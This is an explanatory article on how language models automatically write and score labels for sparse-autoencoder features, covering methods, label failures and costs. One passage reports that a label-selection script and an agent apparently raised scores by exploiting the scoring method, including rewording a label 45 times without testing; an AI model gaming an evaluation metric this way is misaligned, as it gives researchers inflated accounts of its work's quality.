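# Labeling millions of sparse-autoencoder features, and how the labels are used

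## What a feature label is and why machines write them

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits a model's activations into a very large set of simpler parts called features. A feature label is a short, plain-language description of what a feature responds to, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Since a single SAE may have millions of features, researchers usually have a second language model write the labels. People use the labels to decide which features to examine or change, and sometimes to draw conclusions about what the model is built to do.

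### From activations to features

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it holds one vector per token, and the running total that every layer adds to is called the residual stream. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so it gives each concept a direction in the space of activations, nearly at right angles to the others. If that is right, the meaningful units are directions rather than neurons, and researchers need a method for finding them.

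Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation vector for one token, with $D$ numbers in it, and let $F$ be the number of features, which is much larger than $D$. The encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

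It multiplies the vector by a row of learned weights, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero (that is all ReLU does). The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the active features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

Each $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$ is a vector of the same length as $\mathbf{x}$. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over a great deal of text:

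$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}\|$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, so the network learns to rebuild each vector from as few features as it can, which is what "sparse" means. In all three of the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, although the largest SAE had more than 33 million features. Other laboratories achieve sparsity in other ways. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept only a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, gave each feature a threshold below which it counts as off.

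A feature's activation varies from token to token and measures how strongly the feature is present in the text. Its decoder direction stays fixed and is what the feature adds to the model's vector when it is present. Evidence about one may not apply to the other, so after Templeton and colleagues showed that a feature fires on bugs in code, they ran a separate experiment to see what it does. They forced it to a high value on a correct program, and the model made up an error message.

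The set of all features in one SAE is its dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to call the learned unit a "latent", to distinguish it from the concepts that the language model may use. This caution is reasonable because an SAE never fully reconstructs the model's activations, so even a perfect label for every feature would leave out whatever the SAE missed. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

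### What a label looks like

Training a sparse autoencoder gives each feature a number but no label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was just number 31,164,353 until somebody looked at the passages that activated it. Today a language model, called the explainer, usually does this. It reads a few dozen passages with the active tokens marked and writes a label. A scorer, which may be the same model, then tests whether the label helps predict where the feature is active.

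In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open version of this procedure. They printed labels for features that were active on one ordinary sentence, in which a man praises an "awesome opportunity" and the resources of a center. They chose the features at random from those with high activation, regardless of label quality. Three of them follow, each with its detection score, which is the share of passages that a scorer, given only the label, correctly sorted into activating and non-activating. Guessing gives about 0.5.

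- "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" (0.95)
- "Adjectives describing a person's expertise or proficiency", with "skilled" and "qualified" among the examples (0.88)
- "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", followed by two more clauses of the same kind (0.68)

The first label fits the sentence, which contains both "her" and "she". The third covers nearly every noun in English, so it hardly narrows anything down. The second has a high score and reads well, but the sentence doesn't mention anyone's expertise. The nearest adjectives are "awesome" and "interested". The feature was still strongly active, so either it responds to something broader than its label or this was a stray activation, and we can't tell which from the label.

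Ideally, a feature is a detector that activates when the AI recognizes a specific concept, which is how Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a web page for a general audience, describes it. Showing that a given feature detects the concept in its label takes evidence, and gathering it can take some work. With the code feature, Templeton and colleagues began from a misspelled variable name in a Python program. The feature also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages. It did not fire on the same misspelling in English prose, so "typo" would have been the wrong label. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so "typo in code" would have been too narrow. Only after these tests did they settle on errors in code, and they add that other features probably cover other kinds of error.

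Two common uses of labels are steering and auditing. Steering means changing a model's output by raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Auditing means investigating whether a model has objectives or behaviors that its developers did not intend or disclose.

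### How many labels, and how long a person would need

Paulo and colleagues show their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, which is 1,280 tokens, or about a thousand words. A person would need about four minutes to read them and probably at least one more to write a label. At five minutes each, a million labels would take about 83,000 hours, or about 42 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year.

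The table applies the same rate to real dictionaries. Except in the rows from Lieberum and colleagues, which count every feature, it leaves out "dead" features. These never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, so an explainer has nothing to read for them.

| Model | Trained by | Features in the dictionary | Dead | Left to label | Working years for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
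| Gemma 2 | Lieberum and colleagues | 16,384 | – | 16,384 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 | Lieberum and colleagues | 131,072 | – | 131,072 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 43 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 114 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 489 |
| GPT-4 | Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 7% | 14.9 million | 620 |

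The total number of features in a dictionary is a poor guide to how many need labels. OpenAI's dictionary has about half as many features as Anthropic's largest but more that need labels. Whether a feature appears dead also depends on the text used to test it. Paulo and colleagues ran a 131,072-feature Gemma dictionary over 10 million tokens of web text in short extracts, and on average 15% of the features in a layer never fired. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

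Even the smaller dictionaries add up to many features, because each covers only one place in a model. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and Lieberum and colleagues trained a 131,072-feature SAE at three places in each, for a total of about 16.5 million features in one mid-sized model. Their main release has more than 30 million, many of them probably near-duplicates. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presents the successor, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one of these models, lists widths from 16,000 to a million features and recommends 64,000 or 256,000 for most purposes, which is more than a person could label in a year.

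In a July 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI described labeling at this scale as intractable for humans. In its own comparison, language models labeled 350 features, while one of the researchers labeled only 35. The human's labels and the models' were of similar quality. If people wrote much better labels, there would be a case for labeling fewer features and doing it by hand.

### Neurons first

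Researchers used this procedure on neurons before they used it on SAE features. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., May 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-4 was given passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. Then, using only this explanation, it predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

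They did this for all 307,200 neurons, but according to OpenAI's post of the same title, the vast majority of explanations scored badly. Just over 1,000, a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those written by people. The explainer may account for some of the poor scores, but OpenAI also raised a more basic problem, which is that no short description, whether by a person or a model, can be accurate for a neuron that represents several unrelated concepts.

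Researchers hoped that short phrases could describe SAE features, and they labeled them with almost the same method they had used for neurons. Templeton and colleagues tested it on 100 random features and 100 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, using the larger Claude 3 Opus to write explanations and then predict activations on text it had not yet seen. The features' explanations predicted activations significantly better on average. For 82% of the features in the sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Paulo and colleagues then labeled whole dictionaries, publishing labels for SAEs with 16,000, 131,000 and 262,000 features, all written by an open model, Llama 3.1 70B.

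### Too broad and too narrow

What would it be for a label to be correct? *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposes a strict reading, on which an explanation amounts to the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to some concept. Few labels will pass, but the reading is useful because it separates two ways of failing. If one treats the label as a rule for predicting where the feature is active, they are failures of precision and of recall:

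- **Precision** is the share of the passages matching the label on which the feature is in fact active.
- **Recall** is the share of the passages activating the feature that the label matches.

The standard example comes from the GPT-2 work, where Leo Gao found a neuron that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" is too broad for this neuron. Suppose a body of text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 50 of them after "don't" and 50 after "can't". The label covers all 100 activations, so its recall is 1, but the neuron is active on only 100 of the 1,000 matches, so its precision is 0.1. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

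Gao and colleagues retell the case, describing the neuron as a feature, because the broad label scored well under the 2023 method, which depends mostly on recall. They also expect the problem to grow in larger dictionaries, because features there are rarer and more specific. A large enough SAE could, for example, have one feature for "don't stop" and another for "can't stop", and an explainer could label both "the word stop".

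Real precision and recall can be much worse than in the example. Gao and colleagues found that measuring precision for English explanations took too much computation, so they used short token patterns instead. For one feature, the pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another, it had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, which made it almost useless for predicting when the feature would fire.

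Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" to mean that the concept is present whenever the feature is active, which is the label's recall, and "sensitivity" to mean that the feature activates on text that fits the label, which is the label's precision. To measure specificity, they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features, chosen because their meaning was plain. The strong activations all fitted the proposed description well, but weak ones fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also responded faintly to other San Francisco landmarks. They had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity, because that requires an unbiased supply of text about a concept. Instead, they did a spot check and found that the bridge feature was the most active of all features on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge, in several languages. So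 even for a famous label, there is fairly good evidence about what the text is like when the feature is strongly active, but little about how reliably the feature activates on text that fits the label.

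## How a label is written from a feature's activations

Whether a label is too broad or too narrow depends a good deal on the text the explainer is given, usually a small selection of passages on which the feature was active. This section follows the process from raw text to finished label in Delphi, the code library released by Paulo and colleagues, because other researchers have since used it as a baseline. The running example is one of their features, which responds to words about going back.

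### Collecting activations

First, a program runs the language model on 10 million tokens of web text, in 256-token sequences, and passes the model's activations through the SAE. It stores the resulting feature activations, their locations and the tokens. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for the library, recommends using at least 10 million tokens.

Ten million tokens is still too little for many features. In the 131,072-feature Gemma dictionary, 30% of the features in an average layer fired at most 200 times, including the 15% that never fired. So an average layer has about 20,000 features with no activations for the explainer to read, and about as many with very few. A feature with 150 activations can still fill 40 passages, but if most of them come from a few web pages, the label may describe the topic of those pages.

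With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length on which the SAE was trained, only 5% of the features never fired. Keeping the short stretches but switching to text closer to the SAE's training data reduced the share of features with fewer than 200 activations from 30% to 15%. In a smaller SAE with 16,384 features, only about 10% had fewer than 200 activations on the original web text. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data. A feature that looks too rare to label may be fairly common in some other kind of text.

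A newer method uses no passages. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's decoder direction into a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to describe it in words. They report that this also works for features the model did not see in training, including features from other SAEs. The method might supply labels for features that never fire in the sample, but checking such a label against real activations would still require finding text that makes the feature fire.

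### From forty passages to one sentence

Next, the program picks 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. For the running example, Paulo and colleagues show five shortened passages: "will return to about its", "will contractively return", "and a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

Thirty-two tokens are about 25 words, which is plenty for this feature. But another feature might fire on statements that contradict something a page earlier. Excerpts of 25 words would leave out the earlier text, so the statements would look unrelated and the explainer would have to guess. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to do badly on such features. Longer passages would mean showing fewer of them or paying for a stronger explainer. The researchers tried other passage lengths and the scores hardly changed, but the comparison covered about 500 features,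 and a few that depend on long context would barely move the median.

The program then marks the active tokens. In the 2023 work on neurons, the explainer got a list with one token and its activation on each line. Delphi prints each passage as ordinary text, puts double angle brackets around the active tokens, and lists their activation values underneath.

The explainer is prompted to write a short description of what the marked text has in common. It needn't mention uninformative examples, and it must not list several possible interpretations. The prompt also includes worked examples, one of which has three sentences containing the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

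The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, answers with a single label. Its label for the running example begins with "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", followed by a note that these often indicate a "return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context". All five printed passages are about going back, but this idea comes only after the much wider category of movement. Taken literally, the label covers "enter" and "climb". It also leaves out nouns, although "a return of responsibility" contains one. Passages that Paulo and colleagues didn't print may explain some of these mismatches.

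But the prompt also encourages labels that are too broad, because every passage in it activates the feature and none is a near miss. If the feature stays at zero on "enter", the 40 passages don't show that. When a feature has two unrelated meanings, the ban on listing interpretations forces the explainer to drop one or find a phrase vague enough to cover both. A feature with no simple meaning still gets a label. Paulo and colleagues expect such labels to score badly, but the score helps only readers who check it.

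### Strong activations or the whole range

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways to choose the 40 passages: taking those on which the feature is most active, drawing at random from all those that activate it, and drawing equal numbers from each level of activation.

For one feature, the label written from the strongest passages described "the concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or protects one thing from another. The label written from random passages also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. It scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the first label. Buffers, buffs and Buffy share their first four letters, so the feature may respond to that spelling rather than to a concept. Neither label describes this spelling pattern.

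For another feature, however, the strongest passages produced the better label. It was about food, eating and leftovers, and it scored 0.89. The explainer's label from the random passages was about tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", and it scored 0.54, little better than guessing. Presumably the weak activations had too little to do with food for the explainer to notice the pattern.

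The table gives the median scores over the whole test set. The fuzzing score measures how well a scorer can tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones, and the embedding score uses a small text-embedding model to compare the label with the passages.

| Passages shown to the explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random, from all activating passages | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
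| Equal numbers from each level | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

On average, the choice makes little difference, though the strongest passages do better on the embedding score. For a single feature it can matter a great deal, as with "buffer" and food. One could write a label each way and keep the one that scores better. Parkhamchuk and Payne did something similar in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, using a simple script that tried several strategies for each feature and kept the highest-scoring label. Its labels scored higher than Delphi's standard ones, but Parkhamchuk and Payne suspected that this came more from exploiting the scoring method than from better labels.

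The comparison also favors labels written from the whole range, because each test used ten activating passages from every tenth of the range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. EleutherAI had found the same pattern on GPT-2 in 2024, and explained that labels should score higher when the passages used to write them and the passages used to score them come from the same distribution. According to Paulo and colleagues, the difference would not have appeared in a test on the strongest passages alone. Labels written from the strongest passages were better at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature.

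Whether a narrow or a broad label is better depends on what the weak activations are. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that weak activations make up more than 98% of all activations and are much noisier than strong ones. If they are mostly noise, the narrow label is correct and the broad label describes the noise. If the feature does respond to several things with different strength, the narrow label leaves out most of what it does. Both kinds of feature probably exist, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. A narrow label is good enough for somebody who only looks at a feature when it is very active, but not for somebody who counts every activation.

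### Giving the explainer more

Increasing the number of passages from 10 to 40 raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, but using 60 brought no further gain (0.73). Including the activation values in the prompt added about 0.01 to the score.

Paulo and colleagues also tried chain of thought, in which the explainer lists a few marked tokens, notes what the passages share, and then writes the label. The median detection score was 0.73 with chain of thought and 0.74 without it. Since it also took much more computation, they left it out of their main experiments. In EleutherAI's earlier tests, chain of thought made the explainer focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

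EleutherAI also gave the explainer the tokens that a feature promotes, meaning those it makes more likely to come next. To find them, one multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$, which the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{s}_i = \mathbf{W}_U \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

The highest entries of $\mathbf{s}_i$ belong to the promoted tokens. Showing these tokens to the explainer didn't significantly improve the scores either, but for some features they are the only useful clue. One feature of Pythia, a small open model, fired on function words and punctuation with nothing in common, and the explainer couldn't label it from those examples. It succeeded when it was given the promoted tokens, which were "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of the same pronoun. The scores may understate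 the benefit, since they only measure how well a label predicts where a feature is active, and a label such as "promotes female pronouns" describes the feature's effect on the output.

### Testing a label and revising it

Parkhamchuk and Payne tested the standard procedure by checking Delphi's labels by hand for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. They rejected 19 (38%). Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input of features that seemed to be about the model's output, three were unclear or far too long, and two were wrong. One of the wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". The 38% rejection rate reflects a demanding standard, which included brevity and a mention of any clear effect on the output. Wrong labels made up 4% of the sample, which was small.

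Many of the broad and narrow labels would fail a simple test, which is to write a sentence that should activate the feature if the label is correct, run it through the model, and check whether the feature activates. Several groups have built systems that run this test and revise the labels that fail.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) add near misses, which the standard prompt lacks. These are sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, so they are the most likely to show that a label is too broad. For the running example, a sentence about entering a room might work. Their explainer also revises its labels step by step, exploring a tree of alternatives. They report that the revisions improve the labels and that the harder test sentences reveal biases in existing methods.

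*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop in more detail. GPT-5 reads the ten strongest passages for a feature and proposes four labels. For each label, it writes a new text that should activate the feature, and the program measures whether it does. GPT-5 then accepts the label, rejects it, rewords it, or keeps it and tries another text. Finally, it combines the accepted labels into one description.

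A few test sentences can settle questions that a label leaves open. On Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, one feature of the model Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". In tests, the feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't". It fires only on "can't". Another label, for a feature of Gemma 2 2B, correctly described locks in multithreaded code. Han and colleagues also tried "He turned the lock on the door", found no activation, and could add that the feature does not respond to locks in ordinary prose.

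Han and colleagues compared the Neuronpedia labels with the revised ones on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. They measured whether GPT-5 could use a label to write text that activates the feature. Averaged over the twelve layers, the Neuronpedia labels scored 0.30 and the revised ones 0.59. They also measured whether the label predicts activations on text that the system had not yet seen, and the averages were 0.64 and 0.71. This smaller gain is more trustworthy because the loop accepts a label when text written from it activates the feature, so the first measure nearly repeats a test that the label has already passed. A label that is too narrow passes that test easily, because text written from it still activates the feature.

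Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could write sentences that should and shouldn't activate a feature, try to disprove its own hypothesis, and steer the model, but these abilities brought no gain. Over 27 features, its labels averaged 81.6% on a mix of detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, against 83.8% for Delphi's. The agent did correctly label some features that Delphi had mislabeled. For example, it found that one feature responds to words about television, where Delphi's label was the preposition "on". In other runs, it reached a correct label and then revised it into a worse one. It once reworded a label 45 times in a row, without running another test, for a 2% gain in the score.

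The two results are compatible. Han and colleagues saw their largest gain on a measure close to what their system optimizes, while Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent was used to improve scores on which Delphi already did well. Revision clearly fixes some labels, especially broad ones that a single counterexample can refute, but there is much less evidence that it improves the average label. It costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so it makes more sense for a short list of important features than for a whole dictionary.

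### Features with several meanings

A single phrase cannot describe a feature well if the feature responds to unrelated things, however often the phrase is revised. This was the main problem with neurons, and SAEs have reduced it but not removed it. Some newer methods therefore allow a label to have several parts. Ma and colleagues build theirs from separate components, and Han and colleagues keep every candidate that passes its tests. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's behavior into "atomic components" and revises the description against real activations. *Semantic Regexes* goes further by replacing free-form sentences with a small formal language that combines basic patterns for wording and meaning. Its labels are about as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent.

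*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) tests most directly whether several labels work better than one. The method takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each group from its 20 strongest excerpts. A feature with one meaning gets five nearly identical labels, so the similarity between the labels is a rough measure of how mixed the feature is. One GPT-2 neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning got labels that included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

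The test measured whether a feature was more active on passages written to fit its label than on control passages, with 0.5 as the chance score. For GPT-2 neurons, the best of the five labels averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for OpenAI's single label. This comparison favors the new method, because the best of five labels will beat a single label even if all five are guesses. In a control experiment that used labels from other neurons chosen at random, the best of five still averaged 0.65. The 0.85 is a real improvement over that control, but the average across all five proper labels was also 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's.

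For SAE features the advantage disappeared. On a GPT-2 dictionary the best of five labels scored 0.57, the same as a competing method, and on a Gemma Scope dictionary it scored 0.54 against 0.58. This may be partly due to the scoring formula, which gives no credit for a tie, because an SAE feature is often at exactly zero on both passages. But the five labels for a Gemma Scope feature also resembled one another more than those for any other kind of feature in the study, so the extra labels could add less. All five came from the top 1% of activations, where a feature is most likely to appear to have only one meaning.

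## What labeling a whole dictionary costs and what a smaller explainer loses

Revising a label costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so doing this for all 11.7 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost $4.6 million to $20 million. An ordinary label, which the explainer writes once, cost less than a tenth of a cent with an open model at 2024 prices. Anyone labeling a whole dictionary will therefore want ordinary labels, and must decide which model should write them and whether to pay for scores too.

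### Adding up the tokens

Companies that run language models charge by the token, with one price for text the model reads and usually a higher one for text it writes. For $N$ features, the bill is

$$C = N \left( T_{\text{in}}\, p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\, p_{\text{out}} \right)$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens read and written per feature, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. A label is only about 30 tokens long, so nearly all the cost of writing it comes from reading the examples. The same formula gives the cost of scoring.

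In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the saving comes from scoring. The older test, simulation, has a model predict the feature's activation on every token. It took about 24,000 input tokens for five passages, while detection and fuzzing took 778.

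The $8,500 roughly matches the cost of writing each label ($3,400 per million features) and scoring it on five passages ($2,540 per million). Five passages is a minimal check, and in its own experiments EleutherAI scored each label on 70, which takes 14 prompts of five. With Claude, one test of that size would raise the bill for 1.5 million features to about $58,000, and running both detection and fuzzing would raise it to about $112,000. The cost of simulation would grow by the same factor, so the newer tests would still be cheaper.

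Paulo and colleagues later put the cost of a million labels at $200, which is lower than the other prices in their paper imply. They estimate that detection on 100 passages takes 17,000 input tokens per feature and costs $588 per 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, or about $0.35 per million input tokens. At this price, the 1,280 tokens of examples alone would cost about $440 per million features. EleutherAI's prompt also had 397 tokens of fixed instructions, and similar instructions here would bring the total to about $580. The activation values printed under each passage would add to that.

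The $200 figure would require a price of about $0.16 per million tokens. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cost close to that in July 2024, but Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as their explainer. Whichever figure is right, it is far less than the cost of paying one person for the 42 working years needed to write a million labels.

These prices are historical, but the same token counts work with any prices. If a small model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a million labels cost about $1,800, and running detection on 100 passages for each feature costs about $18,000. None of these totals includes the cost of running the language model and its SAE over the text to collect the passages.

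### Scoring costs more than writing

The table gives costs per million features, scaled up from the estimates by Paulo and colleagues. The first row is the $580 calculated above. All scoring costs are based on 100 passages per feature.

| Task | Input tokens per feature | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the label | about 1,700 | $580 | – |
| Detection | 17,000 | $5,900 | $55,000 |
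| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $6,800 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

Detection alone costs about ten times as much as writing the label, and detection plus fuzzing costs more than twenty times as much. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages in their main experiments, which doubles these scoring costs. The cheaper form of simulation requires the model's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt. The companies behind the best closed models don't provide these, so simulation with Claude would cost $2.2 million.

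About 70% of the tokens in a detection test are instructions and worked examples repeated in every prompt. Some providers charge less for repeated text, but even if it were free, detection would cost about $1,800 per million features, four times as much as reading the examples used to write the labels.

At the same rates, labeling whole dictionaries with Llama 3.1 70B costs the following amounts. The last row covers all 126 dictionaries of this size that Lieberum and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 9B.

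| Dictionary | Features to label | Labels only | Labels and detection | Labels, detection and fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, one place in the model | 131,072 | $76 | $850 | $1,700 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 11.7 million | $6,800 | $76,000 | $155,000 |
| GPT-4 | 14.9 million | $8,600 | $96,000 | $197,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, every place | 16.5 million | $9,600 | $107,000 | $218,000 |

A company that trains frontier models can easily afford any of these sums. A university group might be able to afford $9,600 but not $218,000, and would be tempted to publish its labels without scores.

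Some scores cost less to get. A random sample is enough to judge a dictionary as a whole, and detection for 1,000 features costs about $6. The embedding score takes 4,000 tokens per feature and costs about $500 per million features, so scoring every label this way costs about as much as writing them all. Paulo and colleagues suggest using it to find the bad labels so that effort can go into improving them. But on 81 labels, its rank correlation with human ratings was only 0.32, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing.

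Some features can be labeled with little or no help from a language model. EleutherAI looked for features that fire on at most twenty different tokens, counting only the top 80% of their activations. It then put each token among 19 random ones and checked whether the feature still fired. If it did, the feature didn't depend on the surrounding text, and a list of tokens describes it well. A substantial share of the features in GPT-2's early layers were of this kind.

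### What a smaller explainer loses

The cost of writing a label is proportional to the explainer's price per token. EleutherAI put the cost of a million labels in 2024 at $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paulo and colleagues compared labels from three models and a person to find out how much quality depends on the explainer. The table gives the median scores. The simulation score is a correlation, so chance level is about zero in that column.

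| Label written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| A person | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Nobody (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Claude's labels scored about the same as Llama 70B's on detection and fuzzing, although EleutherAI estimates that the whole job costs more than six times as much with Claude. Paulo and colleagues had not tuned their prompt for Claude, and they think its labels might have been better if they had. Claude did somewhat better than the open models in EleutherAI's earlier tests, and OpenAI found in its 2023 work on neurons that the average score rose with the explainer's capabilities. A stronger explainer probably helps up to a point, and Llama 70B was probably already near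 that point for short labels like these.

On detection, the 8B model's labels beat a random label by 0.19, compared with 0.23 for the 70B model's labels, so they keep about five sixths of the larger model's advantage. On fuzzing, they keep about three quarters.

It would be more useful to know which features the small model gets wrong than to know its average loss. An average loss of 0.04 might mean that every label is slightly vaguer, or that five labels out of six are as good as before and the sixth is worthless, because a label that falls from 0.74 to chance loses 0.23. Slightly vague labels could be good enough for someone browsing thousands of features. But if one label in six is worthless, an auditor who relies on a single feature might be relying on a worthless label, even though the average loss is small.

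The middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85 for the 70B model and from 0.59 to 0.81 for the 8B model. Both ends of the range were 0.04 lower for the 8B model, which looks more like a general decline than a sharp drop in a few labels. Some labels could still have got much worse while others improved.

The 8B explainer's medians for detection, fuzzing and simulation are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.26. In a separate comparison, Paulo and colleagues kept the labels fixed and changed the scorer, and the 8B scorer had exactly the same three medians. They don't explain the match. If both rows come from one experiment, or if the 8B model scored its own labels, a weak scorer could account for some or all of the decline, which would also explain why the whole range moved down together. So the size of the loss at 8B is less certain than it appears from the table.

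The human comparison is weak for a different reason. The person labeled only 100 features, and scores vary so much between features that a median over 100 of them can easily be off by 0.02, so small differences mean nothing here. The person stands out only in the simulation column, with 0.36 against 0.30 for Claude. Paulo and colleagues conclude that human and model labels are similar, which is true for detection and fuzzing. But simulation requires more detailed labels, since the scorer must predict which tokens activate the feature and how strongly. Perhaps people include details that the cheaper detection and fuzzing tests do not measure.

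### Training a small explainer for the job

A small model may find the right label on some attempts but not others. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research group Transluce sampled five labels for a Llama 3.1 8B neuron that fires on fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB". One label listed these fragments and scored 0.86. Another, which included "mentions of stability, reliability", scored 0.08, presumably because the explainer based it on the meaning of words like "stable" rather than their letters. Three of the others scored 0.28 or less, so a single sample had a good chance of being a poor label.

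The obvious remedy is to generate many labels for each feature and keep the best. Choi and colleagues did this, then trained the explainer on the best labels so that it would write labels like them on the first attempt. Their procedure had five steps.

1. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 candidate labels for each set of top-activating passages from 2,000 random neurons.
2. A simulator predicted each neuron's activations from each candidate, and the program kept the candidate with the highest correlation on new passages.
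3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on these winners.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and the simulator again chose the best.
5. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on winners from 8,000 neurons, to get an open explainer that anyone can run.

The simulator was another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, trained to output a number from 0 to 10 for each token. Because of this training, it needs only the label and the passage, not the long prompt an ordinary model would need.

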